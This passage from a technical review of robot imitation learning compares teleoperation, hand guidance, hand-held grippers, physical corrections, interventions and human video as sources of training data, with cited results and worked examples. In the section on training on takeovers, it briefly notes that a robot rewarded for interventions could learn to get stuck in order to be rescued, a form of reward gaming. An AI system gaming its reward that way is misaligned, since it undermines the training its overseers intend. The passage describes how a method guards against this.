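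Suppose a wine glass stands in the gripper's way. If the gripper moves 1 centimetre to the left at this point in every recording, the variance is 0. If it moves 1 centimetre left in half the recordings and 1 centimetre right in the other half, the average action is straight ahead. Every action is 1 centimetre from that average, so the variance is 1 square centimetre. A policy that learned only the average would hit the glass. The diffusion policies that Li and colleagues trained, which produce movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, can represent both options, but each option is then learned from only half the recordings.

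State diversity is the range of positions that the recordings cover. Li and colleagues estimated it in the same way, from the variance of the states. It helps when a policy strays from the demonstrated path, because recordings of the surrounding area contain examples of what to do there.

The two properties can conflict, because a person who struggles with a controller reaches more positions but acts less consistently in them. The measure of consistency also compares only the positions of the robot's body and ignores the camera images, so it counts it as inconsistent when a person goes left because the glass is on the right in one recording, and right because the glass is on the left in another. Li and colleagues argue that this affects all devices equally, because the objects started in the same places for each.

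### Three devices in the same hands

Li and colleagues used a single demonstrator so that differences between people would not affect their comparison of devices. The demonstrator had never used any of the devices and practised equally with each. The tasks were opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing the pump on a hand sanitizer bottle. The demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations of each task with each device, 900 in total, and switched devices after every ten. The researchers converted all the recordings to the same format and trained a separate policy for each combination of device and task.

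Hand guidance produced the best policies for the drawer and the glass, with a large margin on the drawer. It did worse on the sanitizer, where the replay had trouble reproducing the force. The data followed the same pattern. Hand-guided recordings had the lowest action variance and the smallest jerks for the drawer and the glass. For the sanitizer, they had high variance, and the commands recovered from the replay did not line up well with the path. Recordings made with the virtual reality controller and the spacemouse generally covered more varied positions.

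These results are limited evidence about generalization because each success rate combines 10 trials in situations like those in training with 10 out of distribution, and the researchers don't report the two separately. A policy that succeeds in all ten familiar trials and four of the unfamiliar ones scores 70%, the same as a policy that succeeds in seven of each. Hand guidance could have achieved a higher success rate on the drawer task by making the robot more precise in familiar situations, without helping it in new ones.

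For the drawer and the glass, the researchers then tried to get both consistency and diversity by combining a small number of hand-guided recordings with a larger number of virtual reality ones. The best policies trained on mixed data outperformed the single-device baselines by 20% on average, and the mixed datasets covered more varied positions than those from any one device. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave a success rate of 75%, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones. This difference is only one trial in 20, so it is more firmly supported that most of the hand-guided recordings could be replaced without a visible drop in success.

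In a study with 12 students, Li and colleagues found that guiding a robot by hand was more physically demanding than using the other devices, but took less practice and was less frustrating and less mentally demanding. Most of the students preferred hand guidance for controlling the robot but would choose remote control for collecting data on a large scale. Remote control can also be uncomfortable. In tests by the Maniformer team, reported in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), operators with a virtual reality headset reported discomfort after 19 minutes on average, compared with 62 minutes for operators who watched a flat screen.

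### A good replay is not a good lesson

Vanc and colleagues compared hand guidance, a gamepad-style joystick and hand gestures as ways to teach a robot. Eight people, most of them new to at least one of the methods, each taught it to pick up a peg and drop it into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. Each task had two or three variants, such as a different peg position, which made 168 demonstrations in total. The robot replayed almost all of them at least three times. The table gives the share of successful replays, with the average length of a demonstration in brackets.

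| Method | Picking up a peg | Measuring with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | 88.0% (17 s) | 83.0% (20 s) | 58.1% (24 s) |
| Joystick | 99.2% (26 s) | 80.3% (39 s) | 53.1% (65 s) |
| Hand gestures | 92.7% (38 s) | 72.2% (42 s) | 48.8% (75 s) |

The joystick did best on the peg task, where the robot could grasp the peg from above without turning its wrist much. Hand guidance did best on tasks that required careful turning or long contact, though its lead over the joystick was small and the study had only eight participants. Hand guidance was also the fastest method on every task, and all eight participants called it the easiest. Still, two said they would rather use gestures in future.

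One explanation for the weaker hand-guided results is that a person guiding an arm focuses on the gripper and may leave the rest of the arm in an awkward position. The movement works at the time, but the robot then struggles to replay it or continue with the next part of the task.

Vanc and colleagues trained no policies. Their robot replayed each recording in the same scene, which tests whether the recorded movement works. A learner also has to work out which parts of the movement matter. Someone with a joystick might move the gripper sideways until it is above the peg and then straight down, and the robot can replay this perfectly. A replay success rate of 99% does not show whether a policy trained on many such recordings would cope with an obstacle in the corner of that path.

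### Whose force did the sensor measure?

A force sensor in the robot's wrist may not solve the problem with the sanitizer, because during hand guidance it can also pick up the teacher's pushing and pulling.

Stepputtis, Bandari and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies*, where two robot arms had to fit a bracket onto four pegs. Eight people taught the robots, either by hand, moving the arms or the bracket, or remotely with a spacemouse. The hand-guided recordings were smoother and took 14 seconds on average, compared with 44 seconds for the spacemouse. The bracket's position near the pegs also varied less between hand-guided recordings. But the researchers considered the force readings from hand guidance unusable, so they used force readings in training only when they came from the spacemouse.

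Each policy was tested 30 times with the bracket in its usual starting position and 30 times with that position varied. Some policies had learned only from recordings with the usual starting position, while others had also learned from recordings where it varied by up to 3 centimetres.

| Training data | Usual start | Varied start |
|---|---|---|
| Spacemouse, usual start only | 100% | 13% |
| Spacemouse with forces, usual start only | 90% | 20% |
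| Spacemouse, varied starts added | 100% | 70% |
| Spacemouse with forces, varied starts added | 93% | 90% |
| Hand guidance, usual start only | 100% | 0% |
| Hand guidance, varied starts added | 100% | 73% |

Varied starts in the training data made the largest difference. Without them, every policy failed in at least 80% of the trials with a varied start, whatever the device and with or without force readings. Adding them raised success by 57 to 73 percentage points. Force readings then added another 20 points for the spacemouse. When the bracket was in its usual place, the policies that used force readings failed two or three times in 30 trials, while the others never failed.

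Without force readings, the spacemouse and hand guidance had similar success rates, 70% and 73%, once the training data contained varied starts. The smoother hand-guided recordings gave no clear advantage. The reason to prefer the spacemouse is therefore the sensor readings it allows, which are useful to policies like the one Stepputtis and colleagues used, which estimates from the sensors how far the task has progressed. With force readings, such a policy can detect that the bracket is stuck on top of the pegs. A neural network trained by ordinary behavioural cloning failed all 30 trials on the same task.

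This study did not test what happens when a policy learns from a teacher's forces, but the brake light example suggests what could go wrong. In a hand-guided recording, a pull to the left goes with a movement to the left, so a policy could predict the movement very accurately from the pull. When the robot works alone, nobody pulls it, so the policy might hesitate or react to contact with a peg as if it were the teacher's hand. Leaving out the force readings prevents this error but also discards the information they carry about the pegs.

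Another option is a device that lets a remote operator feel the robot's contact forces, provided that the policy can use what the operator felt. Across five tasks that involve contact, *Wrench-ACT* (2026) reports an average success rate of 76.8% for policies that learned to output forces from recordings made with such a device, compared with 34.8% for policies that learned to output positions from the same recordings. Position policies trained on virtual reality recordings reached 40%. The extra feedback for the operator therefore brought no gain on average until the policy's actions could specify how hard to push.

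The robot's own stiffness can also distort a remote demonstration. In Maniformer, an experienced operator used a robot to open a door, wipe a whiteboard and carry a box with two arms. The operator succeeded in 80% to 87% of attempts when the controller tracked positions rigidly, and in all of them when it gave way on contact. The peak force on the door also fell from 120.5 to 34.6 newtons. These figures measure the operator's performance, not a trained policy's, but repeated struggles with a door can end up in the training data too.

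### What the operator could see

A flawless demonstration can still leave out the reason for its most important choice. The Maniformer team showed this with a task in which a two-armed robot had to pick up a block with its nearer hand, but the block lay outside its cameras' initial view. The team trained three policies on different kinds of recordings and tested each 30 times.

In one kind of recording, the operator stood in the room, saw the block and immediately reached for it with the correct hand. A policy trained on these recordings chose the correct hand 50% of the time, no better than chance. Giving the operator the same view as the robot raised this only to 53%, because the operator already knew where the block was and still reached without looking. When the operator made the robot lean over and look before reaching, the policy chose correctly every time. It completed the whole task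 60% of the time, compared with 33% and 40% for the other two policies.

More recordings of the same kind would not have helped the weaker policies, because nothing in the images before the choice of hand could explain that choice. In this experiment, the policies had to guess. In a less controlled setting, they could learn a spurious cue instead. If the block usually lay on the left when a certain lamp was on, a policy could learn to choose a hand by looking at the lamp, and it would appear to work until someone moved the lamp.

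The team tested only remote control, but the risk should be at least as great with hand guidance, because the person guiding the arm stands beside the robot, sees the scene directly and can feel when the gripper touches something. A remote operator can be restricted to the robot's cameras, but the 53% result shows that this helps only if they also have to search for what they need.

Showing the operator less than the policy will see can even help the policy generalize. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people use a spacemouse to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes while watching through cameras on the robot. For some recordings, the software hid the shape of the hole from the operator but kept it in the images used for training. An operator who can see the hole turns the peg to the right angle straight away, while one who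 can't has to try different angles until the peg goes in. That strategy also works for shapes the policy has never encountered.

In one comparison, policies learned only from demonstrations with square and star-shaped pegs and were then tested on two new shapes. After ordinary demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 20% of attempts with a plus-shaped peg and 17% with an ellipse. After demonstrations with the hole hidden, it succeeded in 100% and 96%. Adding moderate random noise to the operator's view also raised the success rates, to 96% and 79%. With too much noise, the operators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the policy did much worse.

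Zisselman and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how far a cloned policy falls short on new tasks. It contains the term

√(I/m)

where m is the number of tasks demonstrated and I is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses. Halving that information shrinks the term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The proof assumes a fixed list of possible actions, so it covers the maze games that they also studied but not a robot arm that moves continuously. In a maze game, they also ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that searching merely produces longer recordings. Players who could see the whole maze supplied as many steps in total as those who couldn't, and the policy trained on their games still did badly in new mazes.

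How the robot is displayed can also affect how well beginners control it. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, asked 18 beginners to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. Some saw the full hand, while others saw only dots at its fingertips and joints, so the hand didn't hide the mug. Beginners succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts when the dots on the thumb and index finger were highlighted, compared with 320 of 600 for those who saw the full hand.

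The better operators did not necessarily produce better training data. The researchers trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. When the policy observed the whole scene as a point cloud, the demonstrations made with the highlighted thumb and index finger gave the lowest success rate of the three beginner groups, 46.3%. When the policy observed the same dots as the operators, plus two points on the mug, those demonstrations gave the highest rate, 57.3%. That was only one percentage point above the next group, each group had just six people, and the two kinds of policy also differed in their internal design. Still, the change in ranking is a reason to choose the operator's display and the policy's inputs together.

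### Which habits a policy picks up

If the reason for a choice is missing from the data, the policy has to base the choice on something else, which can lead to causal confusion in the strict sense. Devices also add corners, detours, pauses and jerks to the movements themselves. A policy can copy these without misunderstanding the task's purpose. They become a problem for learning intentions if a learner interprets them as preferences, or if they happen to coincide with something in the scene that then triggers them.

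Detours are the best documented of the flaws that policies copy from demonstrations. Maniformer trained four policies, each on 100 demonstrations, to move a block with each arm in turn. It replaced between none and 80% of the demonstrations with versions that contained pauses and detours. At 80%, the average path in the demonstrations was 21.5 centimetres longer than in the clean set, and the policy's path was 19.4 centimetres longer, so the policy kept about 90% of the extra distance. It also took 29% longer to finish, although the robot could have taken the shorter route every time.

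Delays in remote control can cause such detours. In a simulation by the same team, operators needed about 13 seconds to reach a target 2 centimetres wide, and about 26 seconds when the researchers added a delay of a fifth of a second. With the delay, they overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then corrected. However, the experiment on copying used a mix of demonstrations with detours added, so no single test measured how a delay affects a trained policy's behaviour.

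Jerks carried over less, with the policies retaining about 45% of the extra jerkiness in the demonstrations. This makes the sanitizer result harder to interpret. Li and colleagues measured large jerks in the commands recovered from the replay, and the policy trained on those commands did worse than the policies trained on remote-control data. But the commands were also a makeshift substitute for the missing force, and the study can't separate the effect of the jerks from the effect of the substitution.

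The evidence that policies learn pauses from demonstrations is mixed. Operators pause when they clutch or wait for delayed images, but the number of brief slowdowns in the Maniformer policies did not rise steadily with the share of contaminated demonstrations. In ten runs, it was 24, 23, 37 and 32 as the share went from none to 80%. A more serious problem is that a policy could plausibly learn to keep a stationary arm still, because the arm stops and the scene hardly changes while an operator repositions their hand. This is untested for these devices, but cloned driving policies have made the same mistake with stopped cars.

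Researchers have so far observed movement along the control axes mainly in recordings. Vanc and colleagues found that joystick paths were broken into segments, while gesture paths became messy when people tried to turn the gripper precisely. Neither they nor Li and colleagues checked whether a trained policy moves in the same segments. It probably would, given how faithfully policies copied detours. A system that infers rewards from the same recordings could also mistake the joystick's limits for the operator's dislike of diagonal movement.

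The software that converts human motion into robot motion can affect how well a policy trained by teleoperation performs. In a test described in *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026), one expert used two such programs to move a box between wine glasses, recording 50 demonstrations with each. One program followed only the operator's hands, while the other also matched the posture of the arms. Policies trained on the second program's demonstrations succeeded about three times as often, possibly because the demonstrations were smoother. A result for "teleoperation" may therefore reflect one laboratory's software as much as the effect of driving a robot remotely.

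### Carrying the gripper without the robot

Hand-held grippers are a middle option between remote control and video of people. The best-known design, the Universal Manipulation Interface, has a wide-angle camera on the gripper, and software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video. The reconstruction can drift or fail when the surroundings have few visible features or the hand moves quickly. In *HiFi-UMI*, the company Simple AI (2026) reduced these errors by adding cameras on the person's head and synchronising all the sensors, and reports an accuracy of 3 millimetres. Its robot carries the same gripper and wrist cameras as the person did, so the contacts and close-up images match those in the recordings, although the robot's arm still differs from the person's.

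The policy never receives images from the head cameras, which are used only to reconstruct the path, but the person can look around the whole room. Hand-held recordings could therefore contain the same kind of unexplained choices as the recordings of the hidden block, although the company did not test for this.

Simple AI compared hand-held recordings with remote control on four tasks: wiping a stain, folding a shirt, putting a remote control in a box, and sorting fruit and vegetables. It used three robot models and tested each policy 40 times per task. The average success rates differed by at most 3.1 percentage points, and neither method was consistently better. But each policy learned from either 3,200 hand-held recordings or about 300 remote-control recordings per task. The hand-held recordings came from many places other than the test room, while the remote-control recordings all came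 from the test room. The result shows that plentiful, varied hand-held data can match a smaller amount of remote-control data from the test room, but not that a single hand-held recording is as useful as a single remote-control one.

Citron and colleagues, however, report that their backpack system collects higher-quality data than an alternative that records without a robot. One possible reason is that a person making a hand-held recording can easily twist an arm or shift their weight in ways the robot can't follow, and nothing stops them. A remote operator can notice when the robot reaches its limits.

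Hand-held collection is faster, though, which can make up for some loss of quality. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) reports that a hand-held demonstration takes about a third as long as one made entirely by remote control. Its method uses hand-held recordings for most of the task and adds a small number of remote-control recordings for moments of difficult contact, which improved success significantly.

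## Interpreting physical corrections

When a person guides a robot's arm by hand, they supply the whole movement. If they instead push an arm that is already moving, the robot gets only a brief force and has to infer what the rest of the movement should have been. Impedance control, the most common way of handling contact, does not involve this inference. The arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. If it carries a cup too high, the person has to hold it down all the way across the table.

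Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong goal. The goal is again a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height, and the robot follows the path with the best score. When someone pushes the arm, the robot first estimates the path they wanted by spreading the push along its plan:

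ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

Here ξ_R is the planned path, ξ_H is the corrected path and μ sets how far a push bends it. U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly while its two ends stay in place. The robot then compares the two paths and adjusts its weights:

θ_new = θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

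θ stands for the weights, Φ for the total of each feature along a path and α for the step size. If the corrected path has more of a feature than the planned one, the weight of that feature goes up. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and carries on. The rule is an approximation to the choice model described earlier, with a penalty for the person's effort and a starting assumption that the old weights were roughly right.

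Because the push changes the weights, it also affects parts of the task that the person never touched. For example, a robot pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second one. If the robot learns the wrong thing from a push, that error also affects the rest of the task.

Ten people tried the method on a real arm that carried a cup for 15 seconds. They pushed less hard and for less time than with impedance control, and the arm came closer to the behaviour the researchers had asked for. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for impedance control. But they didn't find the robot easier to predict, and one person said it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". Each task had only one unknown weight, so a push had little chance of teaching the robot about the wrong feature.

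### One push, two lessons

Suppose a robot plans to carry a cup through five points, all 40 centimetres above a table and 50 centimetres to one side of a laptop. The robot gives height a weight of 0 and distance from the laptop a weight of 0.3, so it prefers to keep away from the laptop. At the middle point, a person pushes the cup down by 20 centimetres. Standing on the laptop's side of the table, they also accidentally pull the cup 10 centimetres towards the laptop. With a simple choice of A, the neighbouring points move half as far as the middle one. The step size is 1.

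| Feature, added up over the five points | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 2.0 m | 1.6 m | 0 | −0.4 |
| Distance from the laptop | 2.5 m | 2.3 m | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The person wanted a lower path, and the robot now prefers one. But the same push removed two thirds of its preference for staying away from the laptop. A second push like the first would bring the weight on that preference to −0.1, so the robot would start to favour paths near the laptop.

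If the laptop had been on the other side of the cup, the same push would have raised its weight to 0.5. The wish the robot wrongly infers therefore depends on where the person stood and what happened to be nearby. If the person always stands in the same place, the error is a bias, and more pushes make it worse.

### Changing one weight at a time

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this problem unintended learning. They address it by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at any moment, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, height changed by 0.4 and distance from the laptop by 0.2, so the height weight still falls to −0.4 but the laptop weight stays at 0.3. This method needs features with comparable scales. If only the laptop distance were measured in centimetres, its change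 would be the larger one.

A simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when every weight could change, and 3.56 when only one could. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules gave the same result.

The researchers then tested both rules with 12 people and a real robot arm, which weighted path length, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle. In one task only the weight on table distance was wrong, while in the other the weight on the cup's angle was wrong too. Participants saw the robot's original path and the path they were supposed to teach.

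When both weights were wrong, changing one at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the assigned goal. When only the table weight was wrong, this method made the robot better at keeping the cup's angle right but significantly worse at learning the distance from the table. A plausible reason is that people tilted the cup as they pushed it down, and whenever the tilt was the larger change, the robot learned nothing about the table.

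In both tasks, fewer updates moved a weight in the wrong direction, although people used about as much time and force as before. They also reported having to undo fewer mistakes, but the researchers had told them which rule the robot was using, and that could have influenced their answers.

The rule has a drawback when someone wants to correct two things at once. If the person in the example wanted the cup lower and also nearer the laptop, the robot would learn only about height and would need another push for the rest. A long push can teach both, because the robot chooses a feature again at each moment. The rule also fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the person had pulled the cup 25 centimetres sideways while lowering it by 20, the robot would have learned only about distance from the laptop.

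Both rules interpret each push separately, which can mislead the robot when several pushes are meant to work together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) gives the example of two robot arms holding a bag near a hat. The person wants the bag kept away from the hat but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the hat brings it closer to the second arm, so the robot concludes that the person wants to squeeze the bag.

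### Pushes about something the robot doesn't measure

Suppose the robot measures the cup's height but not its angle. Someone twists the gripper to straighten the cup, which also lowers it slightly. The robot detects only the change in height, so under either rule it will learn to carry cups lower.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for wasted effort. They calculate the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the real push was much harder, the person probably meant something else, an idea that *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) had introduced. The comparison gives an estimate of the rationality coefficient for a single push:

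β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

u is the real push, u\* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of independent directions of force and λ is the cost of effort. Take k = 2 and λ = 1, and suppose that the robot knows only about height. A push with 3 units of force downwards and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10. A push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, and its squared size is 9, so β is 1. If the person pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, the squared size is 25 and β falls to 0.06.

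The robot uses β to estimate the probability that its known features explain the push, and multiplies the change in weights by that probability. At a probability of 10%, the weight on height in the cup example would move by 0.04 instead of 0.4. To calibrate the estimate, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. Even pushes aimed at a feature the robot lacked changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned from these accidental changes.

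Another 12 people compared this method with one that used a fixed β. The new method kept the robot significantly closer to the assigned behaviour when the robot didn't know the feature they wanted to correct, but there was no significant difference when it did. Participants noticed less unintended learning but didn't feel that the robot did the tasks any better. The latter makes sense, because ignoring a push about the cup's angle doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone could stop and ask what they meant.

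Their method can also fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature happens to correlate with it. They showed this with full demonstrations, in which 12 people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot could measure distance from a laptop but not from a person. Some paths avoided both, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Paths that avoided the body but passed close to the laptop gave it low confidence in every explanation. The more features a robot measures, the more likely one of them is to fit a push by coincidence. The opposite error is also possible, since a clumsy push about a known feature can look like a push about a missing one.

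### When people step in

Large robot policies such as VLAs have no short list of weights to adjust. A person who sees one going wrong usually takes control for a while, and engineers use the recorded actions for further training. These interventions cover situations caused by the robot's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations often miss. But they cover only the mistakes that someone noticed and thought worth correcting.

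Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot during training on three tasks. Many earlier simulations had assumed that people react to a bad action as soon as they see it. In the recordings, however, the robot's latest action was about as good just before an intervention as at other times. What set interventions apart was a lack of progress over the preceding steps. The researchers therefore modelled people as likely to intervene when

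V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

where V measures how promising the situation is and δ is the least progress that people tolerate. They ranked six training methods by final success, and simulated people who followed this rule produced the same ranking as real people.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that the decision to intervene depends on the preceding motion, and that many interventions come very late. *MILE* (2025) models people as weighing what they expect the robot to do against the effort of stepping in. If that is right, an awkward takeover device will reduce the number of small corrections in the data, even if people's standards stay the same.

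People may leave a robot uncorrected even when they don't approve of what it is doing. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people, who each watched a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes and could correct it by hand. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the others.

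| | Poor robot (25%) | Good robot (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Without correction, the poor robot would have failed about 48 times per person, and people let about five of those failures pass. With the good robot, they let less than one failure pass per person but made about five needless corrections. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. A missed correction does more harm than a needless one, because a learner that treats a lack of correction as approval will count the failure as correct behaviour.

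Even a perfectly attentive supervisor can miss that a policy relies on a spurious cue. The policy in the previous section that relied on the lamp would make no visible mistake until someone moved the lamp, so nobody would intervene. Evidence of the problem has to come from something other than corrections. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines corrections with demonstrations and preferences.

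### Training on takeovers

People's actions during an intervention are also imperfect examples. In the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, these actions were further from the best available action than the actions in ordinary demonstrations were. By the end of training, the robot's choices in the same situations were at least as good as the person's. Sometimes the person and the robot had different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Copying every correction could then keep the robot from settling on either one.

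Q-OIL therefore gives the robot a bonus for actions taken during interventions, which encourages it to explore them. Because reinforcement learning passes credit back to earlier steps, a simple bonus would also reward the mistakes that made the person step in, and the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. To prevent this, the method uses two estimates of how good an action is. One includes the bonus for the current action, while the other ignores bonuses and supplies the value of everything that follows. The researchers report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots, and improvements to existing VLAs on two tasks that require both arms.

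*BEE* (2026) is closer to the idea of changing one weight at a time. It predicts how a person would correct each action of a VLA and how much the correction would vary in each direction of movement. Training keeps the policy close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary. This should filter out random slips, but not consistent habits, such as always pulling the cup towards one's own body.

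In *OopsieRecover* (2026), the person also states what the correction means and assigns it to a category, which can rule out some unintended interpretations. The method treats the steps just before a takeover as evidence of the behaviour that went wrong, but this evidence is weaker when the person intervenes late. If a robot grasps a cup badly and then hesitates for several seconds, the last steps before the takeover show the hesitation, and the bad grasp may fall outside the recorded window. Wang and colleagues likewise advise giving less weight to the motion before a correction when the robot performs poorly.

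Engineers can also tell operators when to step in. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator completes the first three to five attempts for the robot. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it explore until time runs out. Once the robot has gone wrong twice in the same place, the operator intervenes on the next attempt, at the point where the error begins. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. This procedure gives the robot examples of avoiding a repeated mistake as well as recovering from it. But a single operator did all the training, so the experiment could not show which of the robot's habits came from that person.

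## Teaching from video of people

Unlike physical corrections, video doesn't require a robot that is already moving or a person close enough to push it. Most recent work uses egocentric video, filmed with a head-mounted camera, because it shows the hands and the objects they touch up close.

Public datasets of human video can be far larger than robot datasets, as the list in *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows. DROID, a well-known robot dataset, took 50 people a year to collect and contains 350 hours from 564 scenes. Egocentric-100K contains about 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 factory workers. Filming people is also faster. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) estimates that one person can film 214 demonstrations in an hour, while controlling a robot remotely takes two people and yields 38 per person-hour. When Ma and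 colleagues compared samples of about two hours of each kind of data, the human movements were smoother, had fewer pauses, covered a wider area and included a greater variety of actions and objects.

### What the camera misses

Video of people contains no robot actions or forces, and it shows the task from a person's viewpoint. *ImMimic* (2025) divides the embodiment gap into a visual gap (people and robots look different) and an action gap (they differ in size, joints, speed and ways of doing a task). A robot that looks more human doesn't necessarily have a smaller action gap. Simple grippers matched the human movements more closely than multi-fingered robot hands did.

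A robot therefore needs to know more than where a person would grasp an object. In *ART* (2026), a robot succeeded in 58.3% of 480 trials when it applied human grasps directly, compared with 86.5% when it used a method that adapted those grasps to its gripper.

To recover the missing forces, *OSMO* (2025) put the same touch-sensing glove on a person and on a robot. The resulting policy succeeded in 72% of attempts at a wiping task that needs steady pressure, more than policies that learned from vision alone. But the loss of force information may not show up in the success rate. In *GIFT* (2026), policies with and without force data both succeeded in all 25 attempts at grasping a cup, but the policy without it gripped about twice as hard, at a median of 2.55 newtons instead of 1.20. That difference could matter a great deal with a fragile object such as a wine glass.

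The viewpoint differs too. A person's head moves during the task, while many robots have a fixed camera above the table and extra cameras on their wrists.

### Turning a hand into a gripper

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to convert hand motion into actions for a two-fingered gripper. The person wears glasses with several cameras, and software estimates the positions of 21 points on each hand. The conversion keeps five of them: the wrist, and the base and tip of the thumb and index finger. The midpoint between the two fingertips becomes the position of an imaginary gripper. Its opening is

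g = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here d is the distance between the fingertips, and d_min and d_max are that person's distances with the fingers closed and fully open. The gripper's angle comes from the wrist and the base joints of the two fingers. The fingertips would be a poor guide to the angle because they nearly meet in a pinch, which leaves no clear line between them.

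If a person's fingertips are 1 centimetre apart when closed and 11 centimetres apart when open, holding a cup 5 centimetres wide gives an opening of 0.4. Holding the fingers around the cup without touching it gives the same value. The conversion also ignores the other three fingers and the palm, so it would represent a person carrying a plate on a flat hand as an open gripper somewhere beside the plate.

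The hand often hides the object it holds, so the software treats the object as fixed to the hand. If the object slips or the person turns it in their fingers, the recorded position is wrong.

Hand tracking can cause the largest errors. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a policy on the same 45 demonstrations of putting bread on a plate, changing only the hand-tracking software, and tested each version 40 times.

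| Hand tracker | What it uses | Robot's success |
|---|---|---|
| Aria (the glasses' own) | two cameras and motion sensors | 95% |
| WiLoR | one colour camera | 45% |
| HaMeR | one colour camera | 32.5% |
| MediaPipe | one colour camera | 0% |

A single camera gives little information about distance, and the three trackers that used one misjudged the hand's depth by 5 to 11 centimetres. This error was systematic, so more video from the same camera would repeat it. WiLoR and HaMeR estimated the shape of the hand about equally well, but HaMeR's estimates jumped around far more from frame to frame. The usual measure of accuracy does not capture this difference.

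Other conversions keep less of the hand's motion. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) summarises each second of human or robot motion in a phrase such as "move forward 3 cm" and adds a short explanation of why the motion suits the situation. The model learns to predict these texts alongside ordinary actions. On a robot that none of the versions had trained on, it averaged 80.1% task progress, 44.9 points more than the best version that used numerical codes instead of phrases.

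A coarse description may work well because the coarse part of the motion transfers best. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) increased the amount of human video a hundredfold while keeping the robot data fixed. The error in predicting how far a robot's wrist moves fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and the robot. The errors for the wrist's rotation and for the fingers did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect that the embodiment gap and tracking errors are the cause. If they are right, plentiful video will help a robot learn where to move its hand but help much less with how to hold a glass.

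### Sorting eggs by colour

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot could learn something from video of people that was missing from its own data. They started from π0.5, a VLA already trained extensively on robot data, and treated people as one more type of robot. They calculated the hand's motion from points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger. They didn't estimate when the hand closed, so the policy had to learn that from robot data.

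In the best-known test, the robot data covered packing eggs into cartons, and five hours of video showed people sorting white eggs into the left carton and brown eggs into the right. The other three tests each used three hours of video showing either an unfamiliar room or unfamiliar objects. Training combined the video with an equal share of robot data from the most similar task.

| Task | Shown only in the video | Robot data only | With video |
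|---|---|---|---|
| Packing eggs | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |
| Tidying a spice rack | a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | a new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |

A robot that ignored colour would place about half the eggs correctly, so 57% is close to chance. The rise to 78% shows that the video conveyed something about the goal as well as the movements, but it doesn't show exactly what the policy learned. If the brown eggs in the video also happened to be larger, a policy that sorted by size would get the same score until it was tested on large white eggs.

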